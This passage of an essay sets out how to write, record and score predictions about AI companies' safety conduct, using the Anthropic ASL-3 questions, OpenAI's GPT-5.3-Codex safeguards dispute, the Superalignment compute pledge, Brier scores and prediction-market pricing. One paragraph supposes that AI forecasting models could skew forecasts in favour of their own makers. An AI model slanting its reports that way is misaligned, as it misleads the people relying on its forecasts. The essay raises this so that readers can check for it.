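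The 47% figure would be a poor forecast for the same four companies, which have little left to weaken. It is more relevant to a company that publishes its first firm promise next year, but the law has changed since most of these companies made theirs. Under SB 53, a large developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine might lead companies to keep their promises or to promise less. A forecaster who expects either effect should record how far it moves the estimate from 47%, so that others can distinguish the record from the forecaster's judgement.

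## Wording, recording and judging the predictions

A base rate such as 47% helps only if people agree on what would count as the event, and most accusations against AI companies are too vague for that. If the prediction is that "the company will put profit first", a critic could claim to have been right after almost any release, because companies hope to earn money from all of them, while a defender could cite any project that lost money as evidence against it.

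A better draft names an actor and a period: "In 2027 OpenAI will put profit ahead of safety." Judges now know whose conduct to examine and over what period, but not what to look for. Adding an act gives "In 2027 OpenAI will release a model before finishing its safety tests." This is still hard to judge, since companies go on testing models after release, and "release" could mean a trial with ten customers. Another draft sets a threshold: "In 2027 OpenAI will sell access to a model that its own framework rates as dangerous, without the safeguards the framework requires." A judge could apparently settle this by reading two documents, though people have disagreed over the results of questions and promises worded about as carefully.

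### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In the 2023 version, the third level, ASL-3, covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show a low level of autonomy. Several people wrote questions about it on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on each other's questions and the person who wrote a question usually judges it.

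In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, explaining that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required these stronger protections unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. Anthropic might remove them later if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. The protections were in force, but Anthropic had not said that any model had reached the threshold.

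The people judging the questions handled them differently. Mowshowitz had written Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* and was to settle it by his "best judgment". It resolved to yes within days. Traders objected that Anthropic had only taken a precaution. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, replied that a model that needs ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model. The rules of Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required an announcement "without hedging". Its author planned to resolve it to yes the next morning, but held off when a trader pointed out Anthropic's hedge.

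Another author judged the same announcement differently in two questions. One required Anthropic to have found that a model qualified. The author decided "not yet" and six months later planned to count Claude Opus 4.5 instead, relying on a sentence that said only that ASL-3 safeguards "were appropriate". The other question, Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, accepted a disclosure by any credible research institution, and there the author provisionally counted Opus 4.

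Two separate questions would have avoided most of this. The first is whether Anthropic will apply the ASL-3 protections to a released model, and the second is whether it will state that a model has passed the threshold. The wording should also have specified that being unable to rule out the danger counts only toward the first question, and which sources were acceptable. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described the announcement as Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3" before explaining the qualification, so a judge who relied on press descriptions could have missed it.

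Wording that closes one gap in a question can still leave another. The forecasting company FutureSearch is following a question on whether Anthropic will reach the next level by 21 May 2027. A yes requires either a statement that a model has crossed a threshold or the activation of the matching safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on expected progress and the company's overall acceleration, and named no model, so the question stayed open. FutureSearch put the chance of a yes at 78%.

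Sometimes a company is clearer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described Astra as a model that might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that Astra did meet it. A pair of questions like those above would have resolved on two different dates, without dispute.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

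On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that roughly means a model could remove the bottlenecks that limit large cyberattacks. OpenAI did this too as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

The dispute was over one table cell in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The cell requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, and contains no other condition. The neighbouring cell, which describes the risk, mentions such a model "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

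OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the company meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher says that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

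The critics have the better reading, because the requirement is unconditional. OpenAI's reading is still arguable, because the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which could mean that a condition on the risk also applies to the safeguard. The framework also allows OpenAI to argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm because it lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have accepted the requirement and argued that the model met it, but it would have had to do so in a safeguards report. In the system card, OpenAI concedes that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for such a report, and that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy.

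OpenAI published its interpretation only on the day it released the model, so outsiders can't check whether it had always read the clause that way. Earlier readings by outsiders are more useful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind.

A forecaster could have copied the cell into the register in 2025, stated how they read it, asked OpenAI in writing whether it agreed, and published its reply or the fact that it didn't reply. The prediction could then have avoided the word "required": "When OpenAI releases its first model rated High in cybersecurity, it will not have published a safeguards report on misalignment in internal use, whatever the model's autonomy." Readers could have settled this by checking the system card, though they might still have disagreed about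 whether OpenAI was obliged to publish the report.

By contrast, a prediction that OpenAI would violate SB 53 might remain unresolved for years. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether there was an investigation.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power, mostly the use of specialised chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised share.

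The promise is hard to check, even though it contains a number. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, notes that OpenAI did not say how it measures compute, what period the commitment covers, or how anyone could verify it. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources did not know whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later.

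| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in the year with 300 | Share of all computing power that year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the company has | 60 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 6.7% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 1.7% |

A New Yorker investigation found that the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. With growth this fast, that could have been enough to meet the weakest reading of the pledge. Accounts from people who watched the company turn down the team's requests for chips make it more likely that OpenAI broke the pledge, but the sources are anonymous. OpenAI later said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, which makes it harder still to judge whether the pledge was kept.

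A checkable pledge would have specified chip-hours as the unit, the total from which to calculate the 20%, the amount due each quarter, the team or type of work that would receive it, and an auditor. A forecaster can't add these terms to someone else's promise, but can ask whether OpenAI will publish, before the four years end in July 2027, the share of its chip-hours that went to alignment research. If it publishes nothing, the answer is no. The register entry should note that this question measures disclosure rather than allocation. A question about the allocation itself would have to be settled by journalism, for instance reports by two named outlets that each cite at least three people with direct knowledge.

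### A finished entry

With these lessons, the prediction about profit might end up like this:

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI, including any company it controls |
| Act | Sells access to a new model that it treats as High or Critical in cybersecurity before publishing a report on its safeguards against misalignment |
| Threshold | Precautionary ratings count. The report must cover use inside OpenAI and give the result of at least one test of a safeguard. A statement that the model lacks autonomy does not replace it |
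| Deadline | The sale begins between 1 January and 31 December 2027 |
| Admissible sources | OpenAI's website and its filings with regulators; for the date of sale only, also Reuters and the Associated Press |
| If OpenAI rewrites its framework | The version in force on 31 December 2026, archived with the entry, still defines High and Critical |
| If OpenAI is silent | If the judges find no report dated on or before the day of sale, they treat it as unpublished. An unrated model counts as High if OpenAI rated its predecessor High or Critical |
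| Judges | The critics choose one, OpenAI chooses another (or a named defender does, if OpenAI declines), and those two choose a third |
| If the judges disagree | The majority decides and the dissenter publishes reasons. If an undecided judge prevents a majority, a fourth person named in the entry decides |

If OpenAI releases no such model in 2027, the prediction is false, and forecasters should allow for that in their probabilities. The judges should also note whether a rival had a better model on sale that day, since readers can't otherwise use the entry to tell racing from constraint. Critics should register the same entry, with the names and ratings changed, for every company whose framework has a similar requirement.

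The line about rewriting matters because companies often have more than one document that could count. Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May alongside its Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI announced that it would also change the Preparedness Framework. A prediction that a company "follows its framework" could be true of one document and false of the other.

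Question writers often cancel a question if the company doesn't disclose the information needed to settle it. The question about Opus 4.5's abilities, for example, was to resolve to "N/A" if Anthropic adopted a policy against disclosing such information. This is fair to people betting on the model's abilities. In a register of predictions about motives, however, it would let a company escape an awkward prediction by disclosing less, even though a decision to disclose less is itself evidence about its motives.

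Judges should be independent of both the forecasters and the company. The author who provisionally counted Opus 4 promised a week-long poll if people disagreed about which institutions were credible, but some of the voters would probably have bet on the outcome. One market on Anthropic's pause commitment instead named a critic and an employee as judges. Judges should write down their decisions separately before conferring, so that readers can see how often they agreed.

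### Keeping the record

A register needs a date that its owner can't alter. The simplest way to get one is to publish the register on a site that keeps its own history, such as the Open Science Framework, where many psychologists register their studies. The owner can also publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. ConductAtlas (2026) stores a time and a hash for each version of a company's policy, which lets it detect even trivial changes. In July it found that OpenAI had replaced a single sentence in the reference section of its Frontier Governance Framework.

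Posting a hash of a prediction file lets a forecaster keep the prediction secret and prove later that they made it, but it also lets them hide wrong predictions. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so a forecaster could post 32 hashes and reveal only the file that turned out to be right. Publishing the predictions themselves, in a numbered list that closes on a stated day, prevents this. Later predictions go into a new list with its own date.

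The results must also be reported for the whole list. A critic who makes 40 predictions with a 10% chance each should expect about four to come true, and those four would look impressive in an article that left out the other 36. Any report on the register should give the total number of predictions, including those the judges cancelled. It should also point out predictions that depend on the same event. If five predictions all fail because OpenAI postpones one model, they provide little more evidence than a single failure.

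Some amendments are harmless, such as repairing a dead link. If an amendment changes the meaning, the old entry should stay in the list for the judges to score, and the new wording should become a new entry. The log should give the date, both texts, the reason and who made the change. Mowshowitz reserved the right to modify his ASL-3 question "for clarity and intent". This is common on Manifold and does little harm there, but it would do more in a dispute about motives, where critics could decide after the event what they had intended.

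### Deviations from preregistered plans

Researchers who publish a plan in advance don't always follow it. In *Comparing Dream to Reality* (2021), Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies from articles that the journal *Psychological Science* had given a preregistration badge. Only two matched their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. Most deviations involved the sample size, the rules for excluding data or the statistical analysis.

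These were early attempts, and a deviation can be sensible, for example when fewer people volunteer than the researchers hoped. Hiding a deviation is harmful because readers who see the badge will assume the researchers kept to the plan.

*The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem on a larger scale, across 300 studies. Researchers often deviated from their plans without disclosing it, and many plans lacked the detail someone would need to carry out the study. A vague plan is in some ways worse than a broken one, since nobody can show that the researchers departed from it. Plans written on more detailed forms were generally more complete, which is a good reason to give every entry in a register the same compulsory fields.

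In *Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021), George Ofosu and Daniel Posner examined 195 plans that researchers in political science and economics had registered, mostly for experiments. The plans varied greatly in clarity and precision, and some of the resulting papers left out registered hypotheses.

Qualitative political scientists, who work from interviews, documents and case histories, rarely preregister their studies. Judging a company's motives is more like their work than like running an experiment. Alan Jacobs (2020) argued in *Pre-registration and Results-Free Review in Observational and Qualitative Research* that they could benefit from preregistering if they said which evidence they would look for and how it would bear on their hypotheses. This is harder when they already know how a case ended, as they often do. Predictions about a company's future conduct avoid that problem, but the people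 making them can still be vague about where they will look for evidence. For example, the prediction "Leaked documents will show that executives overruled the safety team" needs a list of the outlets or court records that the judges will check.

### Predictions from the companies

Companies could also register predictions about their own conduct. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research organisation GovAI, proposes a related exercise for AI models. A regulator would build a more varied set of safety tests from those a developer had already run. The developer's staff would read a description of the new tests in a monitored place where they could not run them, and predict whether the model would succeed at each task. The regulator would compare the predictions with the results. Getting only about half of these yes-or-no predictions right would suggest that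 the developer understood its model poorly.

Predictions about conduct are different because the company controls the outcome. If Anthropic predicts that it will give outside evaluators more access, it can make the prediction true, so the prediction is a promise with a deadline, which is still useful. Outsiders learn more from a forecast when the company is under pressure to act otherwise. Suppose a company gives a 5% chance that it will loosen its pause commitment within a year, and then loosens it because a rival has caught up. It would have to explain why it had thought this so unlikely when competition was its main excuse.

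Chan suggests comparing the developer's accuracy with that of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model. Outsiders could likewise forecast the company's conduct from public information. If their forecasts were regularly more accurate than the company's, the company would have been either careless or not candid in the forecasts it published. The company would have to answer the same questions as the outsiders, because if it chose its own, it would choose questions it could not get wrong.

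Chan warns that if a regulator punishes developers more for underestimating a model's abilities than for overestimating them, developers will have a strong incentive to overestimate, and suggests judging the reasoning as well as the answer. A company penalized for every wrong forecast about itself will learn to make only uninteresting predictions. It may also refuse to take part because its lawyers advise against it. FutureSearch expects Anthropic to become more cautious about formal declarations now that it has sold shares to the public. The register should record a refusal, but lawyers might give a sincere company the same advice as an insincere one.

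Chan is unsure that registering predictions is worthwhile even for models, because a developer could learn more by running more tests. That objection is weaker for companies' conduct, since nobody can test a company on many versions of the same decision.

### Precise questions that miss the point

The finished entry about OpenAI is much easier to judge than "the company will put profit first", but it covers less. OpenAI could make the prediction false without becoming any more careful, by publishing a thin report on one test of one safeguard on the morning of the sale. It could also have excellent safeguards and make the prediction true by publishing the report a day late. More precise wording also makes it easier for a company that has read the entry to do only what the wording requires.

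This makes Mowshowitz's decision on ASL-3 look better. He had asked whether a dangerous model would come out, and he took Anthropic's decision to protect against the danger as the best available evidence. The author who insisted on an unhedged announcement kept to the wording, but ended up measuring how Anthropic phrases its blog posts.

A poor proxy can weaken a test more than an unreliable judge does. Suppose a racing company has a 60% chance of sacrificing a real precaution for revenue in a given year, and a constrained one has a 20% chance. If outsiders could observe perfectly whether this happened, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Now suppose they use a precise question about published reports instead, and it has the same answer as the real question 80% of the time. The chance of a yes is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 under racing and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 under constraint,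 so the ratio falls to 1.75. A panel that answered the real question directly and was wrong 10% of the time would give a higher ratio, about 2.2.

That calculation assumes that the panel's mistakes are random. Judges who know which side a verdict would help may err toward the side they favor, and a critic and a defender could then both keep the opinions they started with. One compromise is to register several precise questions about the same conduct and one broad question for the panel. Using several precise questions makes it harder for a company to satisfy them all for show. The broad question could be whether OpenAI gave up a precaution in 2027 that it had called necessary and could have afforded. The register should report the panel's answer separately, with each judge's reasons, so that readers who distrust the panel can still use the other results.

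## Getting probabilities from prediction markets and forecasters

Each entry in a register also needs a probability. Forecasters can estimate one from base rates and their own judgement. They can also consult several websites that publish live probabilities for future events. Some of these sites derive them from betting, and others pool the forecasts that people submit.

### From a price to a probability

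On Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 30% chance. The trader expects to gain 0.3 × $1 − $0.20, or 10 cents, per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the event is less likely than the price implies sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where neither side sees enough profit to continue, so people usually read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance.

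This reading is correct only if the market is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the contracts that trade at 20 cents end up paying out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. He fitted the equation

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the price, P is how often the event really happens, and logit(x) means log[x/(1 − x)]. If a is close to zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi, b was 1.73 when more than a month remained. Leaving out a, a price of 20 cents then corresponds to a chance of only about 8%. For entertainment contracts over the same horizon b was 0.96, and 20 cents meant about 21%. Le has no category for the conduct of AI companies, so a forecaster can't tell which correction to apply.

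On Manifold, a play-money site, a program takes the other side of bets when no other user will, and it raises or lowers the price by a formula after each bet. Until someone bets, the price is the one the question's author chose, or 50% by default, so it contains no information about what a crowd believes.

Metaculus pools estimates without trading. Users enter a probability and can revise it, and the site has long displayed a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80%, the mean is 29% but the median is 20%, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answer is. Forecasters don't need anyone to bet against, so Metaculus can get estimates on questions that nobody would put money on.

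### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities were from what happened. For each question, take the probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. In this invented example, a critic and a defender of a company made four predictions each:

| Prediction | Outcome | Critic | Critic's squared error | Defender | Defender's squared error |
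|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It releases a model before publishing its safety report | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
| It lobbies against an audit bill | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| It dissolves a safety team | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| It stops using an outside tester | 0 | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.16 | | 0.19 |

The critic has the better score even though three of the four events never happened, because the defender was confidently wrong about the first. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Four questions are far too few to show whether the critic or the defender is the better forecaster.

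Critics get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a critic thinks an event has a 20% chance, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 40% or rounding down to zero gives a worse 0.20.

Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If each event on a list has a 5% chance, someone who answers 5% every time can expect a score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular company. Critics who mostly register predictions about unlikely scandals may get good scores just by giving low probabilities.

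### How accurate markets and forecasters are

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the daily Brier scores of real-money markets and poll-based models for the 2024 American elections. Every market was more accurate than every model on the national presidential race. Kalshi also beat all the models on the state and Senate races, and Polymarket scored better than Kalshi in each of the seven battleground states.

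The markets' lead over the models is less impressive than the number of comparisons suggests, because results in neighbouring states and on successive days are closely related. In one battleground state, Kalshi scored 0.281, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A trader who used FiveThirtyEight's model for control of the House of Representatives to bet against Kalshi's prices would have made 32 cents per dollar. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days and attracted little money, which hurt their accuracy. A market on whether a company will publish a safety report would probably resemble these district markets more than a market on a presidential race.

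There is less recent evidence on play money. In 2023 Vincent Luczkow compared Manifold's prices halfway through each market with the eventual results, and they matched fairly well. But that is an average over thousands of questions, many of which had far more traders than a question about AI safety usually gets.

Expert forecasters were clearly better than the public and AI models in 2024. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public about 0.121, and the best AI models 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a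 year earlier he had argued that AI models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Metaculus found much the same in its own contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last difference could easily be luck (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so selecting the best ones mattered.

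Liquid markets are still hard to beat. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents forecast the tournament's 104 matches and none beat the betting market. The agents also made similar predictions, so averaging them would remove few of their errors. But in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, a claim Alexander believed. Football betting attracts a lot of expert money, while Kalshi lists many obscure questions on which a tireless researcher may find mispriced bets.

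AI forecasters are useful to a register mainly because they can give a probability for every entry, including those no trader would bet on. Alexander explains that an AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software that guides its research, so a forecast of Anthropic's conduct may come from Anthropic's own model, which is an obvious conflict of interest. If the register used models from several companies and published which model produced each probability, readers could check whether each model's forecasts are more favorable to its own maker.

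### The event and the motive

Even a perfectly calibrated price is a probability that something will happen, and the contract pays out whatever the reason. Suppose a market puts a 20% chance on a company releasing its next model before finishing the safety tests it promised. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the company is either racing or sincere but constrained. The price is then a weighted average:

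P(early release) = P(racing) × P(early release | racing) + P(constrained) × P(early release | constrained).

Many combinations of numbers give 20%. Here are three people who would all consider the market's price exactly right:

| | Critic | Defender | Someone who finds the question uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the company is racing | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of early release if it is racing | 26% | 65% | 20% |
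| Chance of early release if it is constrained | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Overall chance of early release | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Confidence in racing if it releases early | 91% | 33% | 50% |
| Confidence in racing if it does not | 65% | 4% | 50% |

Because all three agree about how likely the event is, they have no reason to bet against each other, and the market can't reveal that they disagree completely about the company. If the release comes early, the critic will be nearly certain that the company is racing, the defender will still think it probably isn't, and the third person will have learned nothing about whether it is.

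Each camp therefore has to publish its own probabilities next to the market's. The critic's entry should give the 26% and the 6%, and the defender's should give the 65% and the 15%. Each entry should also state how confident the critic or defender was in the explanation beforehand. From the 20% alone, readers could not tell afterwards whether the early release supported anyone's view of the company.

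The market price is still a useful standard of comparison. A critic who claims to understand a company better than other people should get better Brier scores than the market over many questions. The comparison has to use prices from the day the critic made the forecasts, because prices keep responding to news until the question closes, and a forecast from January will nearly always look worse than a price from December. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) makes this point about AI models, whose knowledge stops at a certain date.

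### Conditional markets

Some markets are meant to get closer to causes by having traders bet on whether one event will happen if another does. A trader might bet that Anthropic will shorten its safety testing if OpenAI releases a better model by June. If OpenAI doesn't release one, the exchange cancels the bets and returns the money. The price is therefore an estimate of the probability that Anthropic will shorten its testing, given that OpenAI releases a better model. Such a market seems well suited to testing the claim that competition forces companies to compromise, because the claim is about how they respond to a rival's actions.

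But a high price for "B if A" need not mean that A causes B. Suppose the technology advances either quickly or slowly next year, with equal chances. In a fast year OpenAI has an 80% chance of releasing the better model and Anthropic a 45% chance of shortening its tests. In a slow year the chances are 20% and 5%. OpenAI's release has no effect on Anthropic in this example, and both companies simply respond to the pace of research. If OpenAI does release the model, the year is probably a fast one, and the chance that Anthropic shortens its tests is

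0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 37%.

If OpenAI doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 13%. If traders priced both markets perfectly, the prices would differ by 24 percentage points, and a defender could mistake this gap for proof that Anthropic yields to competition.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by making the condition more detailed, for example by asking separately about fast and slow years, with an agreed measure of speed, but this splits a small group of traders among even more markets. Another way to get a conditional probability is to divide the price of "A and B" by the price of "A", but small errors in the prices can cause large errors in the result. With prices of 6 and 20 cents, the estimate is 30%. If each price could be wrong by 2 cents, the estimate could be anywhere from 18% to 44%.

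### What people have asked about AI companies

Most real-money questions are about products, people and prices. Bettors on Polymarket have traded on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's browser, and on whether Sam Altman would return as chief executive after the board dismissed him in 2023. Both Polymarket and Kalshi have run markets on which company's model will lead a public ranking. The best-known AI question on Metaculus is when somebody will announce a general AI system, which concerns capability rather than how any company behaves.

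Manifold has more questions about safety because anyone can write one. They include the disputed questions on Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and several on whether companies will pause. Such questions seldom have many traders, and a single wealthy user can dominate them. These examples aren't a complete count, but Kalshi and Polymarket have fewer safety questions for a simple reason. A clause in a safety framework takes longer to resolve than a football match and interests fewer people. In January 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten.

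*Mantic Monday* later quoted an explanation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Informed traders profit only if others lose, and he thought only three groups would keep losing money: people with bad judgement, people who use a bet as insurance, and people who pay to learn the answer. The last group could fund questions about safety, but few people have a reason to pay because everyone else can read the resulting price for free. A foundation that wanted prices for a register would probably have to subsidise the markets.

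Valuation markets can still help test claims about motives in one way, by estimating how much a principled act cost a company. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms, and Anthropic's supporters saw its stand as a sacrifice. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Another market's estimate of Anthropic's value when it sold shares fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within days. Meanwhile, Claude rose from 120th to first place in Apple's App Store.

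If those prices were right, the stand did Anthropic little harm, which makes it weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appeared. But Anthropic could not have known that the price would recover. For judging motive, the harm its executives expected matters more than the harm that resulted, and a price from just before the decision would have been the best guide to what they expected.

### Few traders and distant deadlines

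Most contracts attract little trading. Le found that the median Kalshi contract had 47 trades in total, and the median political contract had 127. With so few trades, a market's price may reflect little more than the opinion of the last person to bet.

An extreme case is Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, which had nine traders and a closing date in 2100. It showed Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48%, and the 13 listed answers totalled more than 350%, although the main rule is to pick the organisation most responsible. No trader would be alive to collect if the event happened. The market's creator wrote in *AI Doom Markets* that its probabilities were "meaningless" while it was empty. A critic could still post a screenshot of the 55% and write that forecasters expect Anthropic to destroy the world.

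Distant deadlines distort prices even in busy markets because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract on an event in 2030 trades at 5 cents, and a trader is sure the event won't happen. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns $1 four years later, a gain of about 1.3% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a savings account would earn more, so the price may stay at 5 cents even if everyone thinks the true chance is close to zero. The distortion is smaller for questions that resolve within a year.

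### Disputed results

Traders bet on what the judge will decide, so the price also reflects their doubts about the judge. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, a Manifold market gave a 41% chance that observers would not consider them free and fair, while a similar Metaculus question implied only 8%. Much of the gap is probably due to the Metaculus rules, which allowed the elections to count as free and fair even if observers noted isolated problems.

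A small ambiguity can make a market's result uncertain. One Manifold market asked who would endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. One review called it "appointment reading" for "doomer-porn aficionados". A trader objected to counting this as a no, because it recommended the book to a certain audience and the publisher could quote it on the cover. The trader had a point about the wording, but the reviewer was plainly mocking that audience, so a no seems fairer. Another user offered 5,000 units of play money to anyone who could cause certain answers to resolve to yes, which gave people an incentive to influence the outcome.

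Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company clearly breaks a promise and a further 30% chance that it does something arguable, which the judges would count as a breach half the time. The correct market price for a breach is then 25%, with 15 points coming from the arguable cases. Readers who take the 25% as the chance of a clear breach will be misled, so a register should ask forecasters for both the chance of a clear breach and the chance that the judges will rule that the company broke its promise.

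### How a market gave away the statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Ten days earlier, a Manifold user who knew about the plan had created a market on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, along with markets for June and July.

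Traders who knew nothing about the statement quickly pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. Other traders, who worked in AI, began buying. Three of them had learned the release date from a member of the group who had seen the letter and the list of signatories. The Center privately asked the market's creator to delete it. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to remove the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. His attempts to hide comments and make the market harder to find only made other users more curious.

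Several people who hadn't been told about the statement worked out that one was coming a week or more before it appeared, but they were less sure of the date. Some insiders had agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply without revealing how much they knew, and others flooded the comments with jokes. One of Manifold's most successful traders had concluded that insiders were involved, but still bet against a release in May and lost. On the morning of publication, a signatory who had waited until the page was public moved the price from 59% to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

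### Bets by AI company staff and the rules against them

Similar bets have since appeared in markets with real money. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* cites a February 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events in 60 accounts. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The timing is suspicious, but a new account isn't proof of inside knowledge, and a fair test would also count the new accounts that bet on the wrong outcome.

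In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he looked at confidential company data and then bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket, making a profit of about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on search trends (Fortune, 2026). None of these cases is known to involve a decision about safety.

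The rules became stricter in 2026. In February the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, warned that traders may break the law if they can influence an outcome, or if they use confidential information in breach of a duty, such as one to their employer (Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026)). On 23 March Kalshi and Polymarket announced measures against insider trading. Polymarket's new rules cover people who can influence the event and people who receive confidential information second-hand, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026).

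A CFTC rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027 will also make exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The rule may miss many traders, since most of Polymarket's trading took place on its offshore exchange as of March (Bloomberg Government, *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows*, 2026). Companies are acting too, including Apple, which restricted its staff's use of prediction markets in November (AppleInsider, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*, 2026).

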